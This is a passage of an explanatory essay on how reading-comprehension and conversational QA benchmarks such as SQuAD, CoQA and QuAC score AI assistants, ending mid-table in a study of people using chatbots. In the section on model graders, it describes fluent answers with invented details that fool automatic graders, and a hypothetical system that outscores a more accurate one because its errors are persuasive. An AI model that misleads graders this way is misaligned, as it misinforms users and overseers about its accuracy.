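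Later papers give a human F1 of 91.2 for SQuAD, up from 86.8 in 2016, and it is not clear exactly why. The researchers revised the dataset from version 1.0 to version 1.1 after its release, and the SQuAD 2.0 paper lists 91.2 for the revised test set without comment. The rise may come from that revision, or from a different choice of which human answer to score as if it were the system's. The same paper notes that scoring a single person's answers, as in 2016, probably understates how well people do. The 2016 figure also varied between parts of the dataset, with the same method giving 90.5 on the development set and 86.8 on the test set.

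Other teams have measured human scores on SQuAD with different people. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a dataset of questions about CNN articles, reports an F1 of 80.7 for people who answered 1,000 of SQuAD's development questions just after taking the NewsQA test. Miller and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers did badly because they did not know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes and got no feedback. The graduate students and postdocs on the team therefore practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the dataset's, before they answered about 1,000 development questions. Their F1 was 95.1.

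| Who answered the SQuAD questions | Questions | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested for *NewsQA* | 1,000 from the development set | 65.0 | 80.7 |
| Crowdworkers, 2016 paper | test set | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| Crowdworkers, 2016 paper | development set | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Crowdworkers, 2018 paper | test set, version 1.1 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Miller and colleagues, after practice | about 1,000 from the development set | | 95.1 |

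All of these people could presumably read an encyclopedia paragraph, so the 14-point gap between the top and bottom rows probably has more to do with knowing where SQuAD's annotators tend to start and stop highlighting than with reading ability.

Human scores also depend on how many people's answers are combined. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected 4.8 answers per question on average and took a majority vote, breaking ties in favor of answering and of shorter answers. The human F1 of 89.5 on that benchmark therefore reflects pooled answers, while the 86.8 reported in 2016 reflects individual ones. *TyDi QA* (2020) reports that combining 25 annotators into one "super-annotator" raised the estimate of human performance on Natural Questions by around 15 points of F1.

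CoQA's human F1 of 88.8 is probably a few points higher because annotators played a game of predicting the original answers. Even so, people who understood the story could word their answers differently. Asked whether Jenny liked her new room, one annotator wrote "she loved it" and another "yes". Reddy and colleagues accept both answers, but they share no words. Human F1 was lowest, at 72.3, on the few questions that the passage did not answer.

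QuAC's human F1 score of 81.1 excludes the tenth of the questions on which annotators agreed least. Choi and colleagues report 74.7 when every question is counted. The exclusion probably removes some questions on which reasonable people give different answers, and an assistant still has to respond to questions like these.

### Systems that passed the human score

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford's yearly survey of the field, records that the best F1 on the original SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018. Systems had passed the human exact-match score earlier, as the SQuAD 2.0 paper noted in 2018. On SQuAD 2.0, the best F1 took ten months to pass the human score, rising from 66.3 in May 2018 to 89.47 in March 2019. Systems passed the human score of 88.8 on CoQA in 2019. No system on QuAC's leaderboard has passed the human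 score, although the best is within five points.

By 2023, the human entry stood 30th on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard and seventh on CoQA's. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how such leaderboards' human scores were produced and concluded that the comparison generally favors the machine. SQuAD's creators, for example, asked people to answer five questions in two minutes, and modest pay may have kept them from doing their best work.

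Their most interesting objection concerns questions whose stored answer is doubtful. A person can only read the text and give the answer that seems right. A system trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same source may have learned a pattern that leads it to the stored answer without clear evidence in the passage. It can then outscore a careful reader on these questions. Declerck and colleagues found errors and ambiguities of this kind in the stored answers of the benchmarks they examined.

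The systems' progress is still real. XLNet, the top model in the 2020 study of new test sets, scored 95.1 on SQuAD, the same as the practised researchers. On new questions about other Wikipedia articles, XLNet scored 92.3 and the researchers 92.4. So on Wikipedia paragraphs the best system matched people who knew the conventions, even on questions it had never seen. On Amazon reviews, though, the same people scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. Readers who took the leaderboard as evidence of human-level reading would not have expected this gap.

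### Marking a helpful reply by hand

Suppose someone asks an assistant what causes precipitation to fall, and it replies, "Precipitation falls because gravity pulls the condensed droplets down." The reference answer is "gravity". The scoring program deletes "the", and one of the remaining eight words is in the reference, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.22. The reply is correct and explains more than the reference does.

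SQuAD's answers average about three words. If every answer were that length, an assistant that always replied with a correct ten-word sentence containing the three reference words would have a precision of 0.3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46. That is lower than the F1 of 0.51 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for a simple statistical model in 2016.

To see how often this happens with actual replies, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, put 301 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, to 12 systems without giving them a passage. Ten systems looked for the answer in Wikipedia. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on people's judgements, and they answered from memory. One received only the question, and the other also saw 64 sample questions with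 their answers. Two of the researchers then used a search engine to judge each of the 1,490 different answers, without knowing which system had written it or whether it was the stored answer. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, mostly where the question was vague or the answer changed with time, and a third person decided those.

| System | EM | F1 | BEM, a trained checker | InstructGPT as grader | Judged correct by people |
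|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, with 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

DPR, which finds passages and copies a span from them, beat the question-only InstructGPT by 33 points on exact match, but InstructGPT was ahead by nearly 13 points when people judged the answers. Giving InstructGPT 64 examples raised its exact match by 21 points and its judged accuracy by 4, so most of what it learned from them was how short the answers should be. Across all 12 systems, judged accuracy averaged 24 points above exact match.

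Word matching also put the systems in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree, is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking by exact match had a tau of 0.23 with the human ranking, and the ranking by F1 had 0.37. The order at the top of the human ranking is uncertain, since InstructGPT led EMDR² by only about eight questions.

Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) expressed a stored answer in different words, such as "Typically, no" for "not required in all jurisdictions". Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, only some of which the dataset had stored, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the stored answer, such as 1960 versus July 4, 1960. About 14% were rejected because of errors in the dataset. For example, the stored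 answer to a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche'", a Maya people, but the correct answer is Mestizos.

The questions from Natural Questions came without a passage, which leaves more room for different wording than SQuAD does, so its figures can't be applied directly to SQuAD. On CoQA, which also supplies a passage, two thirds of the human answers are copied from it word for word. But a chat assistant still tends to answer in sentences when it is given a text.

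*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), from McGill University and the company ServiceNow, comes closer to the benchmarks' conditions. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2, questions from three datasets, one of them conversational, with several Wikipedia passages for each question. They kept only cases in which the right passage was among those supplied, so a missing passage could not explain a wrong answer. Two graduate students judged each of 1,200 replies and agreed on 92% of them.

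People accepted 961 of the replies. Of these, 22% were correct by exact match, and their average F1 was 0.45. Nearly half of the accepted replies, 448, had an F1 of 0.3 or less. The researchers examined these and found that the most common reason for the low score was that the reply contained more than the reference. For example, "yes, he is member of the band" has an F1 of 0.29 when the reference is "yes". Of the 239 replies that people rejected, just one was correct by exact match.

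A low F1 is therefore weak evidence that a chat model's reply is wrong, because many good replies also score low. A reply that matches the reference exactly, though, is almost always right. F1 tracked correctness much more closely for the span models of 2018, which could only copy short phrases, and it became less reliable as replies became more like those an assistant gives.

Word matching can rank systems differently from human judges, depending on the questions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared the two methods for five systems on two sets of questions. On TriviaQA, whose quiz questions usually have a single name as the answer, both methods ranked the systems in the same order. On Natural Questions, which uses people's searches and often has answers that aren't a single name, the system ranked last by word matching came third when people judged, and the one ranked third fell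 to fourth.

### Replacing the word count

One remedy is to stop penalizing length by using recall alone, the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. The McGill and ServiceNow researchers found that recall matched people's judgements much better than F1 did, averaging 0.85 on correct replies and 0.23 on wrong ones. The explanation about gravity and droplets would get a perfect score, but so would "Not gravity" and a reply that listed gravity, wind and magnetism as possible causes. Recall works when replies are straightforward attempts to answer the question, but training a model to maximize it would soon produce long lists.

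Another remedy is to write reference answers as patterns that allow for variations in form. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on 444 questions from a 2002 competition whose organizers had stored their answers that way. Pattern matching ranked the systems much as people did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT, but its scores were too low by almost 10 points on average. The best system from 2002, a heavily engineered statistical program, scored 88.1% under pattern matching, ahead of every modern system in the comparison. The two InstructGPT versions overtook it only when people marked the answers.

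The third column of figures in the table above comes from BEM, a BERT model that Google researchers trained on pairs derived from SQuAD to recognize whether two answers to a question are equivalent. The fourth comes from InstructGPT itself, which classified each candidate answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and the stored answer. Both agreed with human judgement far better than exact match did, with tau values of 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for InstructGPT.

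The model graders also made a new kind of error by accepting answers with untraceable statements. People had rejected 86 answers that InstructGPT gave when it was shown only the question, and 47 of these contained statements that nobody could trace to a source. These 47 answers were typically long, fluent and detailed. BEM accepted 18 of them, InstructGPT accepted 30, and GPT-4, which the researchers also tried as a grader, accepted 9. As a result, InstructGPT as a grader put the question-only version nine points ahead of the version given examples, while people put it four points behind. The graders were too strict on other answers. Of the 493 answers that exact match had rejected but people had accepted, GPT-4 rejected 137 and BEM rejected 217.

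Errors like these matter most when their rates differ between systems. Suppose a grader accepts 89% of correct answers and 13% of wrong ones, roughly as GPT-4 did on the 1,200 replies in the McGill and ServiceNow study. A system that is right 70% of the time would score 66. A second system is right only 68% of the time, but writes its mistakes so persuasively that the grader accepts 35% of them. InstructGPT accepted its own wrong answers at that rate. The second system would score 72. It scores higher despite being less accurate because its errors are harder to notice, which also makes it worse for users.

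Researchers still adopted model grading because word-overlap scores fail on long replies and human graders cost money. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in 20 Indonesian languages, first counts a reply as correct if it contains the stored answer. Because this might be too strict, it also uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to compare each reply with the stored answer and score it from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (completely correct).

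Gemini 2.5 Flash is much stronger than the InstructGPT of 2023 and would very likely catch more of the invented detail, but it would still depend on the reference answer. If that answer is "K'iche'", a grader told to mark by it should fail the model that says "Mestizos". In the 2023 study, the automatic graders did hardly better than exact match on questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. A grader that checks for the reference answer also doesn't assess whether the rest of the reply was useful. It could give a 5 to the assistant that gave the man with the wet concrete an accurate definition of showers.

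### General-purpose models on the three benchmarks

Developers of general-purpose language models have continued to report SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC scores, usually after showing the model a few examples of the format and without training it on the dataset. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model came close to the best specialized systems on CoQA but fell far short of them on QuAC. Llama 3 scored higher than GPT-3 on QuAC in Meta's 2024 report, but still well below the specialized systems. On SQuAD 2.0, Declerck and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT did 20% worse than the best systems.

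CoQA suits such models because its answers are short and free-form. After seeing a few examples, a model that has understood the story will often write "Three" or "Annie, Melanie and Josh" just as the annotator did. QuAC's answers are spans of about a dozen words that a particular teacher chose to copy. When the student asks what Daffy Duck was like in his first film, the reference answer is "assertive, unrestrained, combative", and a model that wrote "aggressive and out of control" would score 0. When the student asks whether he was the star, the reference answer is "barely more than an unnamed bit player in this short", and a model that wrote "He had only a small part" would also score 0.

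In the QuAC paper, Choi and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical system that always returned the sentence containing the answer and always recognized when there was none. It would get an F1 of 72.7, against 81.1 for people, and would match the human level on 62.7% of questions. It would fall more than eight points short of people only because it didn't trim the sentence as a teacher would. A model that puts the answer into its own words could lose much more.

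Abstaining also accounts for part of the gap in scores between assistants and specialized systems. About 20% of QuAC's test questions have no answer in the section, and a system gets the point only if it gives the agreed signal for "no answer". An assistant that tried to help with all of these questions, for example by answering from general knowledge, would lose about 20 points however good its answers were. Specialized systems learned the signal from more than 80,000 training questions.

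Some of the gap may still reflect weaker reading, since a QuAC question can depend on a detail several turns back. To separate this from the effect of the format, people would have to mark general models' QuAC answers one by one, as Kamalloo and colleagues did for Natural Questions. They found a 59-point difference between InstructGPT's exact-match score and its judged accuracy, which is a reason to expect the format to explain much of the gap on QuAC.

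Overlap with training data would instead raise the scores. All three benchmarks have been public since 2018, and QuAC and SQuAD draw on Wikipedia, which nearly every language model has trained on. OpenAI found the source text for most of SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC in GPT-3's training data. In the cases its researchers inspected, the data contained the passages but not the questions and answers. A model that has seen the passages has some advantage, but GPT-3 did badly on QuAC despite this.

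A later model trained on FLAN, which includes all three benchmarks, has learned from many examples of the annotators' phrasing, even if its training data contained no test questions. This alone would tend to raise its word-overlap score, without making it any better at explaining a passage to somebody.

### When people's preferences and benchmark scores diverge

People strongly preferred OpenAI's finished InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was built from. But during development, training on people's preferences lowered its scores on SQuAD and several other public tests, including one on reading passages with numbers and one on translation.

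The researchers called this a cost of alignment. They tried to reduce it by continuing to train the model to predict ordinary text, of the sort GPT-3 had learned from, while training it on people's preferences. This recovered much of the lost performance without reducing people's preference for the model, but the model still scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD.

The score may have dropped because the model became worse at finding answers in a text, which would matter to someone asking about a lease, or because it kept the skill but began to answer in sentences, which lowers F1. The remedy partly worked, which suggests that the model had lost at least some of the skill, but the scores alone don't show how much. Either way, a developer who had chosen between the two models by their SQuAD scores would have picked the one that people liked less.

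Most of the requests OpenAI trained on came from customers of its API, and the most common kind was for a piece of writing. SQuAD consists entirely of questions about a supplied text, but these were a small fraction of the requests, so the people ranking replies rarely had reason to reward a three-word span.

People may want more than the bare answer even when a question calls for a single word. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues at IBM, 2021) examines yes-or-no questions, such as whether Cadbury's creme eggs are on sale all year round. "No" is correct, but whoever asked probably wants to know when they can buy one, which according to the passage is between 1 January and Easter Day.

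The researchers had annotators mark the sentences that supported the answer to about 3,000 such questions, then trained a model to find sentences like these. Three of the annotators compared its choices with those of two models trained without the markings, on 77 questions from each of two datasets, without knowing which model was which. They found the text it highlighted relevant for 55% of the questions in one dataset and 58% in the other, compared with 45% and 32% for a standard reading model. All three said that, in general, they preferred to see the paragraph with the evidence highlighted.

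The three readers had already spent weeks marking evidence, so they don't represent the public. They were also stating a preference, so the study doesn't show that highlighting helped anyone understand or act on an answer. The finding is still directly relevant to CoQA, where "yes" and "no" make up about a fifth of the answers. CoQA's annotators highlighted a rationale for every answer, which is the kind of evidence these readers wanted, but the rationale doesn't count towards the score. A system that answered "Yes, her granddaughter Annie was coming over" would get an F1 of 0.25 against a reference of "Yes".

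Some questions in the IBM study had no single right answer. One person asked whether you need to say "check" in chess, and the passage says that players customarily announce it in informal games but rarely do so in formal competitions. A stored "yes" or "no" would therefore be wrong for some readers. Among the questions that several annotators had labelled, 16% in one dataset and 27% in the other had some annotators marking evidence for yes and others marking evidence for no. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that a system could handle the chess question by asking the person what kind of game they are playing.

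## Recorded conversations compared with live ones

If a system answered the chess question by asking what kind of game the person was playing, CoQA and QuAC could not score the rest of the conversation, because a crowdworker has already written the next question in reply to another person's answer. The standard evaluation also gives the system the human answers to earlier questions, called the gold history, instead of its own.

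### One dialogue run in three ways

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses a QuAC dialogue about the Australian punk band Frenzal Rhomb as an example. The student asks what the band's first song was, the teacher answers "Punch in the Face", and the student asks, "How did it fare?" A system tested on this dialogue wrongly replied to the first question that the text did not contain the answer. The table shows what the system would see next in each kind of test. The last question in the table is invented.

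| Kind of test | What the history gives as the first answer | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| Gold history | "Punch in the Face" | "How did it fare?" |
| The system's own answers | no answer | "How did it fare?" |
| Live questioner | no answer | "When did the band form?" |

With the gold history, the system loses the mark for the first question but is then given the song's name and can look for how the song did. With its own answer in the history, the "it" in the next question refers to nothing, and the system has to answer a question that nobody would have asked at that point. Only the live questioner responds to what the system said. She may never find out that the text names the song, and neither of the other tests would record that.

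### Putting a system's own answers into the history

In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) kept CoQA's recorded questions but replaced the gold answers in the conversation history with those of SDNet, the 2018 model they were testing. SDNet's F1 on the development set fell from 76.0 to 71.6, and its scores fell on all five kinds of passage.

In one story, a girl walking in the woods is scared while her dog takes an interest in something in the bushes. SDNet answered "little" to the question "How about the dog?" The next question was "How did he feel?" SDNet answered "was acting very interested" when the conversation history contained the right answer about the dog, but when the history contained its own answer, "little", it answered "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl.

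Results for the children's stories, broken down by length of question, show where such errors do their damage.

| Length of question, in tokens | F1 with gold history | F1 with the system's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 63.4 | 38.2 |
| 3 or 4 | 59.9 | 50.3 |
| 5 or 6 | 61.0 | 54.9 |
| 7 to 9 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| 10 or more | 60.2 | 60.4 |

The gold history inflates a system's score most on the short questions typical of CoQA, because a question like "Where?" depends entirely on the history. A ten-word question usually names the person and the event it concerns, so an earlier wrong answer does little harm.

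On QuAC the losses were larger. *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering* (Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci, 2021) tested two versions of BERT that mark which words of the passage earlier answers had used. With the gold history they scored 63.4 and 64.4, compared with 54.4 for a plain BERT that ignored the history. With their own earlier answers as the history, they scored 53.5 and 54.2, slightly below the plain BERT.

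Part of that advantage had little to do with following a conversation, because QuAC's teachers rarely give the same stretch of text twice and a model can improve its guesses by avoiding text from earlier answers. To check whether the two models had learned this, Siblini and colleagues marked the correct answer to each question as if it had already been given, and F1 fell to 41.7 and 40.7. Someone who repeats a question because the first reply confused them would get a worse answer from such a model. QuAC hardly ever exposes this problem because its students almost never reworded an earlier question.

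Both teams then trained models partly on their own answers to teach them to cope with a flawed history. On the children's stories, this raised SDNet's score from 54.1 to 59.1, compared with 61.6 with the gold history. On QuAC, the better of the two BERT models rose from 54.2 to 58.1. A version that saw the earlier questions but not the earlier answers did about as well, at 58.3. Siblini and colleagues called for tests with users, because a wrong answer should change what a person asks next, and recorded questions are fixed.

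### Live conversations with four systems

Li and colleagues, at Princeton, ran such a test on four systems, all span models built on BERT or a close relative of it. The simplest, which they call BERT, reads the last two questions and answers along with the new question and the passage. GraphFlow adds a network that traces links between the question, the history and the passage. HAM learns which earlier turns matter for the current question. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fourth, ExCorD, which is trained to give similar answers to two forms of each question, the original and one that makes sense alone. In the paper's example, "Was he close with anyone else?" is rewritten to ask whether Leonardo da Vinci was close with anyone other than his pupils Salai and Melzi. ExCorD had the highest published F1 on QuAC among the systems Li and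 colleagues considered.

Crowdworkers talked to the systems about 100 passages from QuAC's development set. Like QuAC's students, they could not see the passage. They received the first question from the recorded dialogue as a prompt and had to ask 8 to 12 questions. The resulting 1,446 conversations, more than 350 for each system, contain 15,059 question-answer pairs.

After each conversation, the worker saw the passage and marked the system's answers right or wrong. These marks were biased. Workers tended to mark "no answer" as wrong without checking whether the passage had one, and to accept any answer of the expected type, such as a date in reply to "When was it?" The researchers had two more people check every conversation. Each read the passage first, then saw the question alone and decided whether it was ungrammatical, unanswerable or answerable. The interface showed them the system's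 answer only if they chose "answerable". If they judged it wrong, they had to mark the right one in the passage. The final verdict was the majority of the worker's and the two checkers' verdicts.

The checkers' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.598, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a question had an answer at all, kappa was 0.679. So even careful readers with the passage in front of them often disagreed, particularly over short and vague questions, which makes the accuracy figures below somewhat uncertain.

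| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with gold history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| F1 with the system's own answers | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Live answers judged correct (%) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Same, answerable questions only (%) | 75.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| Live questions that had no answer (%) | 34.6 | 20.6 | 34.1 | 33.2 |

Only the order of the systems can be compared between recorded and live conversations. F1 scores were in the sixties on the recorded ones and accuracies were above 80% on the live ones, but this doesn't mean that the systems did better with live people. Word overlap undercounts good answers, and more of the live questions were easy to answer correctly. For example, almost any span is a correct reply to "What else is interesting?"

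### Why BERT and GraphFlow changed places

GraphFlow beat BERT by 1.7 points with the gold history and trailed it by 1.6 in live conversation. The difference comes from how often each model replied that the passage had no answer. BERT did so on 42.3% of live questions. It caught 95.2% of the unanswerable ones, but a quarter of its "no answer" replies were wrong, or about one live question in ten. GraphFlow abstained on only 14.7% of questions and was nearly always right when it did, but it missed more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones. Li and colleagues trace GraphFlow's misses to its design, which uses a separate, hard-to-tune network to decide when to abstain.

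People also asked the two systems different questions. A third of the questions to BERT had no answer in the passage, compared with a fifth of those to GraphFlow. People can follow up on any text they receive, even the wrong text, but when they keep hearing "no answer" they have to guess at a new topic, and they often guess one that the passage doesn't cover.

The accuracies can be rebuilt from these figures:

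BERT: 34.6% × 95.2% + 65.4% × 75.9% = 82.6%

GraphFlow: 20.6% × 72.5% + 79.4% × 83.2% = 81.0%

If 20.2% of the questions put to each system had been unanswerable, as in the recorded dialogues, and their accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions had stayed the same, BERT would have scored 79.8% and GraphFlow 81.0%. BERT's lead therefore depended on people asking it more of the questions it handled best, and its frequent abstentions probably prompted many of them. Someone who wanted to learn about the topic might well have preferred GraphFlow. The lead is also small. With about 3,700 questions per system, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 1.8 points, and more if answers within a conversation tend to be right or wrong together.

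ExCorD led HAM by 2.3 points when both were given the gold history, a difference that can take years of leaderboard work, but the gap shrank to 0.1 in live conversation. The gold history can't be the reason, because ExCorD's lead grew to 4.0 points when each system had to rely on its own answers. More likely, ExCorD gained its extra points by choosing spans closer to the ones QuAC's teachers had copied, while people accepted HAM's spans as readily.

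The larger differences between systems did appear in both measures. HAM and ExCorD were the best two, and BERT was well behind the other three on answerable questions. In one dialogue about a rock festival called Vortex I, the fourth question was who played. BERT, which is given only the last two exchanges, replied that there was no answer, while the others listed the bands.

### Repairing the recorded questions

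Live conversations cost money, so Li and colleagues looked for a way to make tests on recorded conversations more like live ones. Replacing the recorded answers with a system's own ranks GraphFlow below BERT, as the live test did, but it also repeats the problem with "How did it fare?" throughout the dataset. In 100 QuAC dialogues run with ExCorD's own answers, 23% of the questions became invalid in one of three ways.

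| What went wrong | Share of invalid questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question refers to something the history no longer contains | 44.0% | "How did it fare?" after the system failed to name the song |
| The question no longer fits the conversation | 39.1% | "Did he retire after his mumps diagnosis?" when the system's answer about the preacher Billy Graham had not mentioned mumps |
| The right answer has changed | 16.9% | What followed "this change in crew", when the system had named a different change in the band Testament's line-up |

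Many of these questions became invalid even though the system had made no mistake. In the first group, 37.0% of cases arose because the system had given a different but correct answer to an open question, and 13.6% because the teacher's answer contained an extra detail that the student then asked about. A system can therefore lose points in this kind of test for giving a good answer that differs from the teacher's.

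To repair questions in that group, the researchers used a program that works out what words like "it" and "she" refer to. If the program found a different referent with the system's answers than with the gold history, they replaced the word with the referent from the gold history, so that "How did it fare?" would become "How did Punch in the Face fare?" The program caught 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of those it flagged were invalid. It turned 68% of the ones it rightly flagged into correct questions that made sense alone, so it repaired about half of all the invalid questions. One failed rewrite was "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

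The repaired test ranked the four systems in the same order as before the repair, and that order fits the live results better than the gold history's does. Li and colleagues also compared each pair of systems passage by passage to see which was better. For most pairs, the repaired test agreed with the live one more often than the other automatic tests did, but its agreement was below 70% for every pair, and chance would give about 50%. Replacing invalid questions with human-written versions was usually worse, because those questions were longer than QuAC's and sometimes confused the models.

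It is unclear how well these results generalize, because they cover one dataset, 100 passages and four systems of a single generation, and the questioners were paid workers who had to ask a set number of questions about topics they had not chosen. The study still gives the most direct evidence that a system's place on a conversational leaderboard can change when it answers a live person instead of recorded questions.

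### Current models when a request arrives in pieces

Today's assistants also read their own earlier replies at every turn. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this hurts their performance. The study used about 600 tasks, such as writing a function, querying a database or solving a school mathematics problem, and split each request into pieces. In one task, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. When the request is split, the user's first message asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add the rate, the target and the melting one at a time. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation.

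Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did each task ten times in each form. Their scores were on average 39% lower when the request came in pieces. Putting all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. The scoring also favored the longer conversations, because a model could try an answer after every message and only its best attempt counted, as Laban and colleagues explain in the version published in 2026.

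The snowball problem shows how this can happen. After hearing the rate and the target, a model might answer that Jay needs three hours. Then it learns about the melting, which cuts his rate to 12 an hour and makes the correct answer five hours. The researchers found that models tend to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier answers. A model's best runs were only about 16% worse than with the full request, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. For a user, the same conversation could go well one day and badly the next.

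In one of their tests, two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time and scored about as well as with the whole text, because each part could be translated alone. CoQA's conversations are closer to this test than to the snowball problem, because each question has its own answer and nothing the questioner says later changes it. A CoQA score would probably miss this weakness even if the system had to work with its own earlier answers.

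Newer models have improved a little. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on more recent models and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Stronger models have come out since.

Question answering seems to suffer less. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) took 750 questions that each need several facts, split each one across messages, and let ten models search a collection of texts after every message. F1 fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, when the search used the whole conversation, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model either way, lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 and drew level with a Llama model that had led it by 5.1 points on complete questions. As with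 QuAC's span models, scores on complete questions were a poor guide to which systems would keep their scores when the questions were split.

They also measured how much of the loss came from rewording. Averaged over their seven search methods, giving all the pieces in one message lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading them over several messages raised scores by 0.6. The largest loss came from a keyword-matching method, which rewording easily disrupts. Spreading the pieces over several messages also allowed more searches and more attempts, which hid a real loss from the conversation itself. When a model had found every relevant text both ways, it still scored 11.6 points lower if the question had come in pieces.

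Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that such losses happen because the model misjudges what the user wants, not because it lacks ability. In the snowball problem, even a perfect mathematician could not allow for the melting from the early messages alone. But by the last message the model has every fact it needs, and a good listener would start the calculation again.

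Training results suggest that models can learn to do this. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to imitate their own behavior on complete requests when the same requests arrived in pieces. Small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete requests. Since no stronger model taught them, they must already have had most of the ability. The result supports Liu and colleagues on that point, though it doesn't show that people would find the retrained models easier to talk to.

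### How closely simulated users resemble people

All these experiments on current models used a program as the user, which makes it cheap to run a thousand conversations and repeat them. Laban and colleagues read several hundred of theirs and found simulation errors in fewer than 5%. But they say the conversations don't represent how people talk to assistants. Their simulated user always states its goal in the first message, eventually supplies every necessary fact and never gives up in frustration, so they expect larger losses with real users.

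The opposite is possible for some users. People don't usually give only one fact per message, and most of the patients who used the health chatbot described earlier sent only one message, so their conversations couldn't go wrong in later turns. But in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared customers simulated by 31 language models with 451 people playing the same role. Both were given the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which a customer asks an AI agent for help with things like orders or flights, and the agent was the same throughout. The simulated customers were more alike than the people and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and complained less often when something went wrong, and these differences could change how often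 the agent succeeded. They also tended to rate the agent more favorably.

This fault differs from the one in the snowball test, whose simulated user withholds information by design. A simulated user can be too helpful or withhold too much, depending on its instructions, and this changes the score.

The errors do not all favor the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so a shop that tested its agent only on simulated customers would know least about how well it serves these people.

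## Studies of whether people get the help they need

Most people talk to an assistant to get something, such as a correct answer or a decision. To measure whether they get it, researchers give people a problem, let them work on it with an assistant, and mark the result. If researchers also test the model alone and people without the model, they can check whether the model's own score predicts how much it helps.

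### Exam questions answered with a chatbot

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran such a study with 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The questions covered physics, three levels of mathematics, and moral scenarios in which the reader judges whether someone behaved wrongly. The researchers recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

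Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot. Some people's chatbot used GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, and others' used Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker one. The page didn't show the model's name. About half of the people tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, and the rest went straight to it. Everyone earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The page blocked copying and pasting of the question, so people had to ask the chatbot in their own way.

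The researchers also tested the models alone, collecting 50 replies to each question. In one test, the model could reply only with the letter of its answer, as many leaderboards require. In the other, it was given the question and the options and could reply in any form, and GPT-4o then picked out its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for people with a chatbot are for those who used it from the start.

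| | Elementary math | High-school math | College math | Physics | Moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (GPT-4o group) | 78 | 41 | 28 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-4o alone, letter only | 74 | 49 | 44 | 96 | 80 |
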